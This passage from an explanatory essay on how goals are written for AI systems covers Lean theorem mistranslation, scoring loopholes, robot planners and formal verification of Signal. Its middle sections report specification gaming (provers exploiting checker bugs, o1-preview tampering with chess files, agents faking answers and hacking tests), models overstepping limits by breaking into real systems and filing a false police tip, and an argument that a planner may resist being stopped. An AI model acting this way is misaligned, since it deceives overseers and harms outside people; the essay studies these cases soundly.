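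The readings are compatible, and together give a mixed answer on competitiveness. A general-purpose model with Lean attached matches or beats the specialised provers in most of these tests, and usually costs less to run. The dollar figures leave out training, which is expensive for a general-purpose model, but its owners can spread that cost over many other uses. So a system with an explicit goal can be fully competitive in formal mathematics.

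But people can read less of how this system works than they could in AlphaProof. AlphaProof's search followed a known formula, although a network supplied the estimates. In h1, the model decides which approach to try, when to abandon it and what to look up. The written goal applies only when the model submits a proof. At the 2025 olympiad, where the models worked in English, the running system had no explicit goal.

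## Meeting the written goal without doing what was meant

A checker compares a result with the written goal. The specification gap is the difference between the written goal and what the people who wrote it meant. AlphaZero had almost no such gap, because players had settled the rules of chess long before anyone programmed them. But mathematicians state most problems in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate each one into a formal statement before Lean can check a proof of it.

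### Mistranslated theorems

AlphaProof's translator correctly translated 60% of 50 olympiad test problems on the first try. Its success rate was 81% in algebra and 77% in number theory but only 33% in combinatorics, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. These figures include some automatic filtering, which compared candidate translations, checked their syntax and ran AlphaProof on them briefly before choosing one.

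A wrong statement can still be a theorem. Lean will accept a proof of this one, for example, if the numbers are natural numbers:

$$1 / 2 * 2 = 0$$

Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2 is 0 and (1/2) × 2 is also 0. With fractions, (1/2) × 2 would be 1. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) uses this example to explain why a question that asks for a value has to specify the type of number in advance. Otherwise a solver could answer either 0 or 1 and prove it.

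The paper describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind and outside contributors maintain. AlphaProof Nexus took its Erdős problems from there. People with expertise in Lean and in the relevant mathematics review every addition, yet contributors have had to correct 291 statements so far:

| Source of the error | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the original text | 140 | leaving out a condition, which made the statement false |
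| Misjudging how Lean treats numbers or operations | 103 | a definition that no polynomial could meet |
| Omitting what experts take for granted | 23 | a question that the source meant only for large numbers |
| Copying errors in the literature | 15 | "equal to" in place of "at most" |
| Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | a bracket in the wrong place |
| A mathematical mistake in the original problem | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

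The definition required every coefficient of the polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those above its degree are all 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was vacuously true.

In problem 728, the Lean version was faithful to a flawed source. The problem asks for whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$, with $a$ and $b$ both larger than $\varepsilon n$, such that

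$$a!\,b! \text{ divides } n!\,(a+b-n)! \qquad \text{and} \qquad a + b > n + C \log n$$

When $\varepsilon$ is below 1, anyone can solve this by setting $a$ and $b$ equal to $n$. Both products are then $n!\,n!$, and $2n$ is greater than $n + C\log n$ once $n$ is large. The interesting cases have $a+b$ only slightly above $n$, so the corrected version adds an upper limit of the same logarithmic form. Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, solved the problem in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution in the literature.

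Tsoukalas and colleagues also report that AlphaProof Nexus first settled problem 125, on sums of numbers with restricted digits, and part of problem 741 under an unintended reading of "density". A set has a natural density only if its share of the numbers up to $N$ approaches a limit as $N$ grows. Its lower density, the smallest value that the share keeps coming close to, exists even if the share never settles. A set can therefore fail to have a positive natural density just because its share fluctuates. After the maintainers changed the wording to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, the agent solved both again.

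In a similar case, Nexus tried to determine whether two families of functions are the same, a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list. It solved the problem for real-valued functions, but Green explained that the intended challenge was the complex-valued case. The agent could not immediately prove that version. Numerical experiments then revealed a possible counterexample, and the agent proved that it was valid.

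Sometimes the error does not matter. One Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 accidentally included an extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof never used it.

An agent that may revise its own problem will often solve an easier one instead. In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave their system nine unsolved questions in machine learning theory and let it reformulate a question when it got stuck. Two runs produced results that matched the original question. The other seven produced special cases, results for restricted methods, or theorems that depended on further assumptions. The system didn't present these weaker results as full solutions because it had to record how each result related to the original question, which a proof checker wouldn't require.

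### Catching a wrong statement

Provers are good at finding these mistakes. The maintainers of the collection regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on its statements, and when people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find errors in the statements. Contributors also add small test theorems to check that a new definition behaves as it should. Tsoukalas and colleagues did something similar for the integer sequences, requiring Nexus to prove that the Lean definition gave the correct first few terms before it could attempt a conjecture.

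Tests of this kind can't establish that a statement is right, so someone still has to compare it with the original. *LeanMarathon* gives this job to a separate agent that can read the statements but not edit them. Before other agents begin the proof, this agent compares the target theorem, its description in ordinary mathematical language and the Lean version. According to the paper, a valid proof of the wrong theorem wastes more work than any other failure in this kind of project, because every step that builds on the mistake is useless.

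In an audit of 100 statements from the collection, *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 unfaithful to the originals. Seven had changed slightly but were still at least as hard, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, so a prover could have proved them without proving the intended result. That is a low rate for a benchmark, but someone who relies on a single theorem needs to know whether its formal statement has been weakened in this way.

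### Faults in the tools around Lean

Some provers have passed the check without proving even the statement they were given. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a case that DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2025, in which their smaller prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, exploited a bug in Lean 4.9.0. A command that searches the library for a useful theorem sometimes failed to mark its output as unfinished, so incomplete proofs compiled without a warning.

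*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a fault in another prover's training set-up. The check made sure that the target theorem's definition was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around it in the file, and it learned to exploit this to collect rewards for proofs that weren't genuine. The developers wrote a program that analyses the structure of each submission to detect such tricks, then resumed training from the 80th step with the repaired reward, after which the cheating largely stopped.

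Lean users now have tools such as SafeVerify and Comparator, which check a submitted proof against a separate file containing the theorem without its proof. This prevents a prover from changing its goal unnoticed. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) supported using such files as a fixed target, but added that the target could itself be a mistranslation.

These faults were in particular programs, and developers could fix them without changing what counts as a proof. A wrong theorem statement is harder to catch because the software is working correctly.

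### Did OpenAI prove the intended Navier–Stokes theorem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a smooth flow can blow up if a suitable outside force acts on the fluid.

Most specialists had been trying to answer the question without a force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the forced version a loophole and quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who accepts that the Clay problem is settled but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". Soon after OpenAI's announcement, three other mathematicians proved that its method can't work without a highly contrived force.

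The official problem, written in 2000 by Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, any one of which would settle it. Statements C and D are about blow-up and allow a force. In simplified form, C and the question that specialists preferred are

$$\text{C: some start and some force lead to blow-up} \qquad\qquad \text{unforced: some start leads to blow-up with zero force}$$

Zero counts as a force, so a proof of the unforced statement would also prove C, but C could be proved without establishing anything about the unforced case. OpenAI therefore had a weaker statement to prove, but the official text offered it.

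According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took the formal statement from that collection and changed only its imports, labels and notation, so it didn't tailor the statement to its result either. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI said it had established C and D but would not claim the prize, and takes this as a sign of how OpenAI rates its own claim. Howlett nevertheless writes that the proof unambiguously solves the problem as the institute worded it, and Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

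A separate objection concerns the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the two arguments differ. In one estimate, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, whereas the closest Lean result needs five. In another, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. They conclude that the Lean code provides no assurance that the paper's argument is right. Liu cites their work as a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established the theorem.

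In an example from the same paper, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x = 0$. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted it because Lean can't check whether a valid proof faithfully translates the original argument. The substitution is welcome if the aim is to prove the theorem, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to find out whether the original argument works.

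So the forced result is a poor example of mistranslation, since the formal statement matched the official one. The official problem itself differed from the question most specialists cared about. In November 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof of blow-up without a force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean.

### Programs that evolve against a score

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, work on problems whose solutions can be scored numerically. People write a scoring program and a starting program. A language model then proposes changes to the code, the computer runs each new version, and the scoring program scores it. High-scoring versions go into a pool and appear in later prompts to be improved. The language model is the learned proposer, and the score is the written goal. Liu notes that such systems work best when the objective is a number a computer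 can calculate.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch on the cap set problem. The aim is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic wraps round after 2. In two dimensions, the largest such set has four of the nine points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). FunSearch evolved a short function that ranks the points. A fixed program then goes through them in that order and adds each point that doesn't complete a line. In eight dimensions, this produced a set of 512 points. The previous record was 496.

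The scorer can confirm this result completely by checking that no three of the 512 points are on a line. AlphaEvolve applies the same method to larger programs. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and that result can also be checked exactly.

Many other problems need a scorer that approximates the goal. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported a recurring "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the scoring instead of real solutions. Some loopholes arose because the scorer tested a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere.

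Suppose, for instance, that a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

$$f(x) = -\sin^2(10\pi x)$$

is 0 at every one of these points, so it passes, although it is negative everywhere else. Testing at a thousand points would catch it, but a function with faster waves could pass that test too. A mathematical proof that the function stays above zero between the test points would close this particular gap.

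*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) presents FunSearch as an example of neurosymbolic AI, with the symbolic part ensuring that the output is valid. The results of Georgiev and colleagues show that this guarantee depends on the quality of the scorer. They also suggest that a better search makes a poor scorer a bigger problem, because the search is more likely to find flaws in the scorer.

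### Winning at chess with access to the computer

AlphaZero could play only legal moves, and a simulator outside the network kept track of the board, so the network could change the position only by making a move.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety organisation, gave language models the same goal in a much less restricted setting. They told the models to win against Stockfish and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. All the models were unlikely to beat Stockfish at chess, but some tried to win by tampering with the game, for example by changing the stored position.

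OpenAI's o1-preview attempted this in 37% of its games and DeepSeek-R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in about 6% of its games. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally tried it only after being told that ordinary play would fail. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

Tampering counts as winning only if "win" means any victory on the computer's record, however it came about. A person given the same instruction would almost certainly assume that the rules of chess applied. AlphaZero's designers never needed to state that assumption, because none of the actions available to their program could break the rules.

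A fixed list of legal moves still leaves some room for exploitation. KataGo's first adversary, for example, won on a technicality of the scoring rules. But that trick depended on one move, passing, and researchers could block it with a few lines of code.

Agents in 2026 also pass tests without doing the task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined 97 tasks graded by comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer. Claude Opus and Sonnet reached their answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and GPT-Sol did so in about half of its runs. In most of these cases, the agent gave a value that matched the reference but appeared in nothing it had read or computed. The researchers checked all 14 of Sonnet's cases and all 49 of GPT-Sol's by hand and confirmed every one.

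Cheating is easier to recognise when honest work can't pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used programming problems in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong value. Every correct solution fails that test, so an agent that passes them all must have cheated. Here too, the instructions explicitly forbade agents to tamper with tests or write code for particular test inputs, and they offered agents the option to stop and explain the problem instead. But the program that accepted submissions checked only whether the tests passed.

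### Test objectives in real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

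Anthropic (September 2026) judged this behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

A later Anthropic report, from October, covers unintended actions Claude took on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

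Poorly written goals only partly explain these incidents. Breaking into the target was an acceptable objective inside a simulation, but the statement that it was a simulation turned out to be false. A more carefully written goal might have included an instruction to stop if the surroundings seemed real. But the models' own judgement failed, and a program can't easily check whether a model has taken such evidence seriously enough.

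### Repairs and the number of possible actions

One reply is that these were all ordinary mistakes, and people fixed them. Nexus solved the corrected density problems, repairing the reward stopped most of LongCat-Flash-Prover's cheating, and contributors corrected all 291 misstated theorems. A written goal has an advantage here, since people can find the faulty line, change it and run the search again.

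The difficulty is that a larger set of actions offers more ways to meet the same written goal. Suppose that each kind of action has a small chance $p$ of providing an unintended route that the designers overlooked. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one such route among $n$ kinds of action is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, the formula gives about 18% for 20 kinds of action, 63% for 100 and over 99.99% for 1,000. Real routes aren't independent, and one repair can close many of them at once. But agents can also combine actions, so designers have far more possibilities to consider than the formula includes.

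Mathematics avoids most of this growth. A prover can write any text, but Lean's small kernel accepts only valid steps, and tools such as Comparator keep the prover from changing the theorem. The remaining danger is that the theorem statement may be wrong, but people can check it before any proof exists and correct it afterwards. A proof of the wrong theorem does no damage in the meantime. In the cybersecurity tests, by contrast, the models broke into other people's systems before anyone could repair the set-up.

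The view that repair gets harder therefore seems right for agents with broad access to computers, but much less convincing for formal mathematics. Developers can still limit what an agent can do, as DeepMind did by restricting AlphaZero to a list of legal moves and Anthropic did by cutting off internet access. This is often a more dependable repair than rewording the goal, but it also rules out many of the tasks people want a general-purpose agent to do. An agent without internet access can't book a flight or maintain a public website.

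## Changing the goal after training: logical goals and robot planners

Editing a faulty goal only helps if the rest of the system then works toward the edited goal. AlphaZero would need retraining to do this, but AlphaProof wouldn't, because its network takes each new theorem as part of its input. *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming* (Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal, 2024) applied a similar idea to puzzles.

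### One network for many goals

They started from DeepCubeA, an earlier program that solves the Rubik's cube and similar puzzles. Its network estimates how many moves a position is from the solution, and these estimates guide a search through possible positions. DeepCubeA learned distances to one fixed goal, and training it for a new goal would have taken more than a day.

In the new version, DeepCubeAg, the network takes in a goal as well as a position. The goal is a list of facts, such as "the sticker at place 12 is red", and any position where they are all true counts as a success. The list can specify a single position by covering all 54 stickers, or allow many positions by covering only a few.

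To make a training example for the cube, the program scrambles it, makes up to 30 random moves, lists the facts that are true of the final position and deletes some of them at random. What remains is a goal that the program knows it can reach. The network's estimate $h$ for position $s$ and goal $G$ then moves towards this target:

$$h'(s, G) = \min_a \big(1 + h(s_a, G)\big)$$

Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. If the best move leads to a position that the network estimates to be five moves from the goal, the target is six.

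Users can write the goal as a rule in answer set programming, a logic language, instead of listing stickers. A solver then finds lists of facts that satisfy the rule. The rule for a solved cube takes two lines: a face is uniform if its nine stickers match the centre, and the cube is solved if six faces are uniform. The search looks for a route to a position that matches one of the solver's lists, and the program checks the position it reaches against the original rule.

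That last check is needed when a rule forbids something. Agostinelli and colleagues give the example of a white cross with no yellow stickers on the white face. The solver's list might include only the cross, so the search could reach a cross with a yellow sticker beside it. The program would then reject this position, get a longer list from the solver and search again.

The table compares DeepCubeAg with the best of three settings of Fast Downward, a planner that needs no training. Each had 200 seconds per problem.

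| Puzzle | Goal | DeepCubeAg solved | Fast Downward solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube | usual | 100% | 0% |
| Rubik's cube | random | 99.4% | 33.8% |
| 15-tile sliding puzzle | random | 100% | 89.2% |
| 24-tile sliding puzzle | random | 99.6% | 26.0% |
| Sokoban | usual | 100% | 100% |

Flexibility cost little. On the usual cube goal, DeepCubeAg's solutions averaged 22.0 moves, compared with 21.5 for DeepCubeA and 20.7 for the shortest possible.

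The researchers then wrote goals that had not appeared in training. DeepCubeAg reached all four new cube patterns from each of 100 starting positions. It put a cross on all six faces in 13.1 moves on average, about half as many as it needed to solve the cube. A solved cube also has a cross on every face, so the search was finding other positions that were easier to reach and that nobody had described to it. Someone who wanted a solved cube but wrote only "a cross on every face" would usually get one of these other positions.

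Some goals were harder. For a pattern of "cups" on four faces, the search tried 42.5 of the solver's lists on average and took over six minutes, compared with about four seconds for the solved cube. In Sokoban, the program succeeded from 88% of starting positions when the boxes had to form a larger box, and from 77% when they had to stand at the four corners around the player. The network may not have caused the failures, because in the examples the researchers show, there was no room for the arrangement. But every training goal was reachable, so the network never learned to recognise an impossible one. In these cases the program ruled out all the lists and reported failure.

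*The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) presents general software for this method. A goal could be, for example, a property that a molecule should have, even if nobody knows which molecules have it. The user still has to supply a test for the goal and code that gives the exact result of every action. Nobody can write such code for a robot in a kitchen, so a robot planner needs a learned world model.

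### LeCun's costs and guardrails

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sketches a machine that plans in this way. A world model predicts the outcome of each possible course of action, a cost module scores the predictions, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a 2023 LeCun talk, records that the machine minimises the cost when it acts, not during training. Changing the cost should therefore change its behaviour at once.

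LeCun also expects such systems to have built-in guardrails, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. A guardrail can be an extra cost for results that people want to avoid:

$$\text{cost of a plan} = \text{task cost} + \text{guardrail costs}$$

Suppose a robot is carrying hot soup. The short route passes close to a person and has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 10. The long route has a task cost of 5 and no guardrail cost. The robot takes the long route because its total cost is lower. LeCun argues that such machines are controllable by design because the guardrail applies to every plan they consider, whereas fine-tuning only makes a language model less likely to misbehave.

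But the guardrail cost depends on the world model's predictions. If the model fails to predict that the robot will pass close to the person, the guardrail cost of the short route is 0 and the robot takes it.

People can't freely edit all of the cost either. LeCun's paper makes the "intrinsic cost", which holds basic drives such as avoiding damage, immutable to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Another module, the configurator, is responsible for the part that varies with the task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes it as preparing the cost and the other modules for each task. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a trained network, so in the full design a network would help to set the goal.

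### A photograph as the goal

*V-JEPA 2* (Meta, 2025) describes a much simpler planner of this type, V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls a robot arm. The user sets its goal by supplying a photograph of the desired result.

One network, the encoder, learned from internet video to turn an image into a representation, a grid of about 360,000 numbers. A second network, the predictor, learned from under 62 hours of robot video how an action changes the representation. The video had no labels for tasks, rewards or success. To score a possible sequence of actions, the program computes

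$$\text{cost} = \lVert \hat{z} - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the predicted representation after the actions and $z_g$ is the representation of the goal photograph. The bars mean that the program takes the difference between each pair of numbers, ignores the signs and adds them up. If representations had only three numbers and the goal were (2, 5, 1), a plan predicted to lead to (2, 4, 1) would cost 1 and a plan predicted to lead to (0, 5, 3) would cost 4.

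The program samples 800 possible actions, keeps those with the best scores, samples again around them and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture and plans again. Planning each action took 16 seconds on one graphics card. With Cosmos, a model that generates video of the future, planning took four minutes per action with a tenth as many samples, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task.

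Meta's researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. The model always moved the arm to a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, while Octo, a model trained to imitate human demonstrations, grasped the cup in 15% and never grasped the box. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo.

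People could change the goal just by supplying a new photograph, but for pick-and-place they also supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the robot holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The program switched pictures after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the robot had achieved what the first one showed. It had no equivalent of DeepCubeAg's final check, so people had to judge whether each trial had succeeded.

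### What the distance measures

The line of code that computes the cost is easy to read, but what it rewards depends on what the encoder represents and how well the predictor works, neither of which anyone wrote by hand.

Meta's researchers plotted the cost of different single moves in one task. The correct move was 0.1 units in one direction, but the cost was lowest at about 0.05. The robot still reached its goal because it replanned after every step. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand, because the model has to infer from the picture which way is left for the robot. Moving the camera can change which action has the lowest cost, even if the code and the intended result stay the same.

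*Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a cleaner test, which replaced only the predictor of a later model, V-JEPA 2.1, and kept its representation and cost function. Success on a set of robot-arm tasks rose from 35.2% to 58.3%. The full Slot-JEPA system, which represents a scene as separate objects, reached 86.1%. On tasks that involved placing an object, V-JEPA 2.1 never succeeded, while the full system succeeded 76.7% of the time. A written instruction to get close to the goal picture is of little use if the network barely encodes where the object is.

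### Planners and general-purpose robot models in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which promises systems that plan and are "controllable and safe". The company's *Official launch* (2026) announced $1.03 billion in funding. AMI Labs had no product by June, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September, one of its vice-presidents said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

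*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the largest test of the method so far. The researchers trained predictors with up to 8 billion weights on 2.9 million recordings from 12 kinds of robot. RoboJEPA scores plans in much the same way as V-JEPA 2-AC but is given only one picture, which shows the final result. The researchers tested it alongside two vision-language-action models from 2025, which take a written instruction and produce actions directly.

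| Model | Goal supplied as | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The planner was better at grasping and lifting, but the general-purpose models were better at the longest task. Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the goals took different forms and the models had different training. The general-purpose models were also not the newest available in late 2026.

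Both kinds of system accept a new goal without retraining, so this advantage isn't unique to written cost functions. But π0.5 never lifted an object when asked to, and the researchers suspect this is because "lift" is rare in the robot data used to fine-tune it. Specifying the goal with a picture of a raised object avoids this problem, but someone had to move the robot and place the object by hand to take the picture, which would be impractical for chores. RoboJEPA also can't take instructions in words.

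Planning is also slow. RoboJEPA needs several seconds to plan a few steps, even with several graphics processors working in parallel. Bigger models do help, since models with fewer than 2 billion weights often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. But the error curves suggest that the largest models have learned nearly all they can from their training data, so further progress will probably require more varied recordings.

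*VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports a different weakness in general-purpose models. In tests on a real arm, π0.5 was better at going to the object named in the instruction, but its movements often broke the arm's safety limits. VLA-JEPA rarely broke them but tended to grasp the wrong object. VLA-JEPA is also a vision-language-action model. It was trained partly to predict representations, and it produces its actions directly, so this result is not evidence for written guardrails.

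Other researchers are combining the approaches. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a model that can act directly or plan by scoring sampled actions. In *JEPA-ICL* (2026), a network predicts the future states that lead to the end of a subtask, and those predictions guide its actions. The system succeeded in 73.2% of tasks on a demanding simulated benchmark, compared with 62.9% for a version of VLA-JEPA. With demonstrations to follow, it succeeded in 75.2%. Such hybrids may well prove faster and more broadly capable. But a model that acts directly has no cost function to edit, just as Lc0 without its search program has no rule for winning to apply.

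### What a cost leaves out

The cost functions in V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA compare only the predicted final state with the goal image. If the arm knocks over a glass on the way and the glass rolls out of view, the cost may not change. DeepCubeAg's goals also describe only final positions, which is harmless when the moves affect nothing but a cube.

LeCun could reply that this is what guardrails are for. In his essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to write them. Some of the drives in LeCun's paper, such as hunger and curiosity, could make matters worse. A capable machine whose cost function penalizes a low battery has a reason to make sure that people can't stop it recharging. Byrnes thinks removing that penalty wouldn't be enough, because almost any ambitious goal gives a machine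 similar reasons to seek control.

LeCun's paper also suggests costs that would make a machine enjoy human company and dislike human pain. It doesn't explain how to compute them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would rate video frames for signs of joy, praise or pain, and designers would train a network on the ratings, freeze its weights and put it in the cost module. Such a module might score a room of people strapped to beds and drugged into gratitude as highly desirable. Because LeCun wants the module to be immutable, later training wouldn't correct the mistake.

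Byrnes adds that the planner would make the errors worse, because it searches for whatever scores well. If a strange plan scores well by mistake, a stronger search is more likely to find it. This is the optimiser's curse again, and a planner that picks the best of 800 samples is quite prone to it. V-JEPA 2-AC's designers took a small precaution against such errors by limiting each movement to about 13 centimetres, because the training data contained few larger ones.

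The forum reply *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to LeCun's design that might meet these objections. A planner does give people something to inspect before a robot moves. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate network to turn RoboJEPA's predictions into video. That network invents some of the detail, so a reassuring video could be wrong too.

Byrnes's worst cases involve machines far more capable than the robot arms in these experiments. The experiments also could not have shown a planner deliberately evading a guardrail, because neither V-JEPA 2-AC nor RoboJEPA has a guardrail in its cost function. Researchers could add one to RoboJEPA, such as a penalty for touching a particular object, and measure whether the arm touches that object more or less often as the search gets longer.

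## AlphaProof Code and Guaranteed Safe AI: formal goals for real systems

A guardrail in LeCun's design is a cost, so a planner can violate it if the alternative has a higher cost. The robot with the hot soup would pass close to the person if the long route had a task cost above 12. Formal verification is stricter. People specify a property that a program must have, and a proof shows that the program has it in every case the specification covers. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof of this kind for the encryption code of the messaging app Signal.

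### Proving a compiled program secure

Most earlier proofs about Signal concerned its protocol, the design that determines which keys two phones create and what they send each other. But programmers can implement a secure design badly, so Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified the instructions that a processor runs. They compiled libsignal, Signal's reference code, into a small command-line program for 64-bit ARM processors. They verified about 140,000 of its instructions, according to Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*.

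The proofs cover the two main parts of a one-to-one chat. The opening handshake, PQXDH, establishes secret keys between the phones using both a conventional algorithm and one designed to resist quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then changes the key for every message.

The researchers drafted the specifications with help from Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents based on Gemini then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not make its task easier by changing the theorem. Five people supervised the four weeks of proof work and wrote none of the proof by hand.

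Readers of the result still have to trust about 26,000 lines of formal definitions, of which roughly 18,000 specify the program's required properties and 8,000 describe what the processor's instructions do. A commenter on *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) asked who would read six million lines, when a paperback has about 10,000. Lean checks the proof, so people only have to read the definitions, which are about as long as two and a half paperbacks, and notice if anything is missing.

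As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into copies of the program. One made it save an unsafe session, and the other broke a check on a public key when two people reconnected. In both cases the agents proved that the faulty program violated a security theorem. The specification was therefore strong enough to rule out some faulty programs, though two known bugs are a small test. The project found no new flaws in the verified code, but it found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, the older mechanism on which the Triple Ratchet builds.

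### One property, from words to logic

One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys should not reveal yesterday's messages. A simplified ratchet shows how this works. It encrypts message $n$ with key $k_n$, then computes the next key with a function $H$ that is easy to run forwards but practically impossible to reverse:

$$k_{n+1} = H(k_n)$$

Both phones delete each key after using it. Someone who steals $k_5$ can compute $k_6$ but can't work back to $k_4$, so message 4 stays secret.

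A formal statement has to specify what the attacker can do and when. For this simplified ratchet, it could say that in every possible run, for every message $m_n$ and every time $t$,

$$\text{Deleted}(k_n, t) \;\wedge\; \text{NoTheft}(t) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\,\text{Learns}(m_n)$$

"Deleted" means by time $t$ neither phone still holds $k_n$ or any earlier key. "NoTheft" means the attacker has stolen no keys before $t$. "Learns" means the attacker can work out the message at any time, even by stealing every remaining key after $t$. The attacker can read and alter everything the phones send.

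The conditions limit the theorem's guarantee. If Bob's phone is switched off when Alice sends message 4, it still holds an earlier key that can be used to derive $k_4$, so the message isn't yet protected against theft. The theorem also covers only the theft of keys, so it doesn't rule out a thief unlocking the phone and reading message 4 in the conversation history.

The simplified ratchet doesn't protect later messages, because a thief with $k_5$ can compute every key that follows. Signal therefore adds fresh secrets to its keys as a conversation continues. Post-compromise security means messages become secret again after such an update, provided the attacker doesn't interfere with it. Chaudhuri and colleagues also proved that, under the conditions in their specification, the handshake keeps its keys secret and an attacker can't impersonate either party.

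### What the proof takes as given

The specification assumes an attacker who controls the network and Signal's servers, and who may steal long-term keys or everything one party's program has stored. But the theorems also depend on assumptions about the rest of the system. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026) gives the fullest account of these limits.

| Part of the system | How the proof treats it |
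|---|---|
| Code for the handshake and ratchet in one-to-one chats | verified as machine instructions |
| Processor | assumed to follow the written description |
| Basic encryption functions | assumed to meet their specifications |
| Generation of keys | not verified |
| Identity keys | each party is assumed to have the other's real key from the start |
| Leaks through timing or power use | outside the proof |
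| Group chats, several devices per person, Signal's servers | outside the proof |

The assumption about identity keys is especially important. When Symbolic Software (2026) modelled an attacker who could replace both people's identity keys, all six security properties it tested failed. Users therefore need another way to confirm that a key belongs to the right person. Signal added an automatic check in August 2026, but the proof doesn't cover it.

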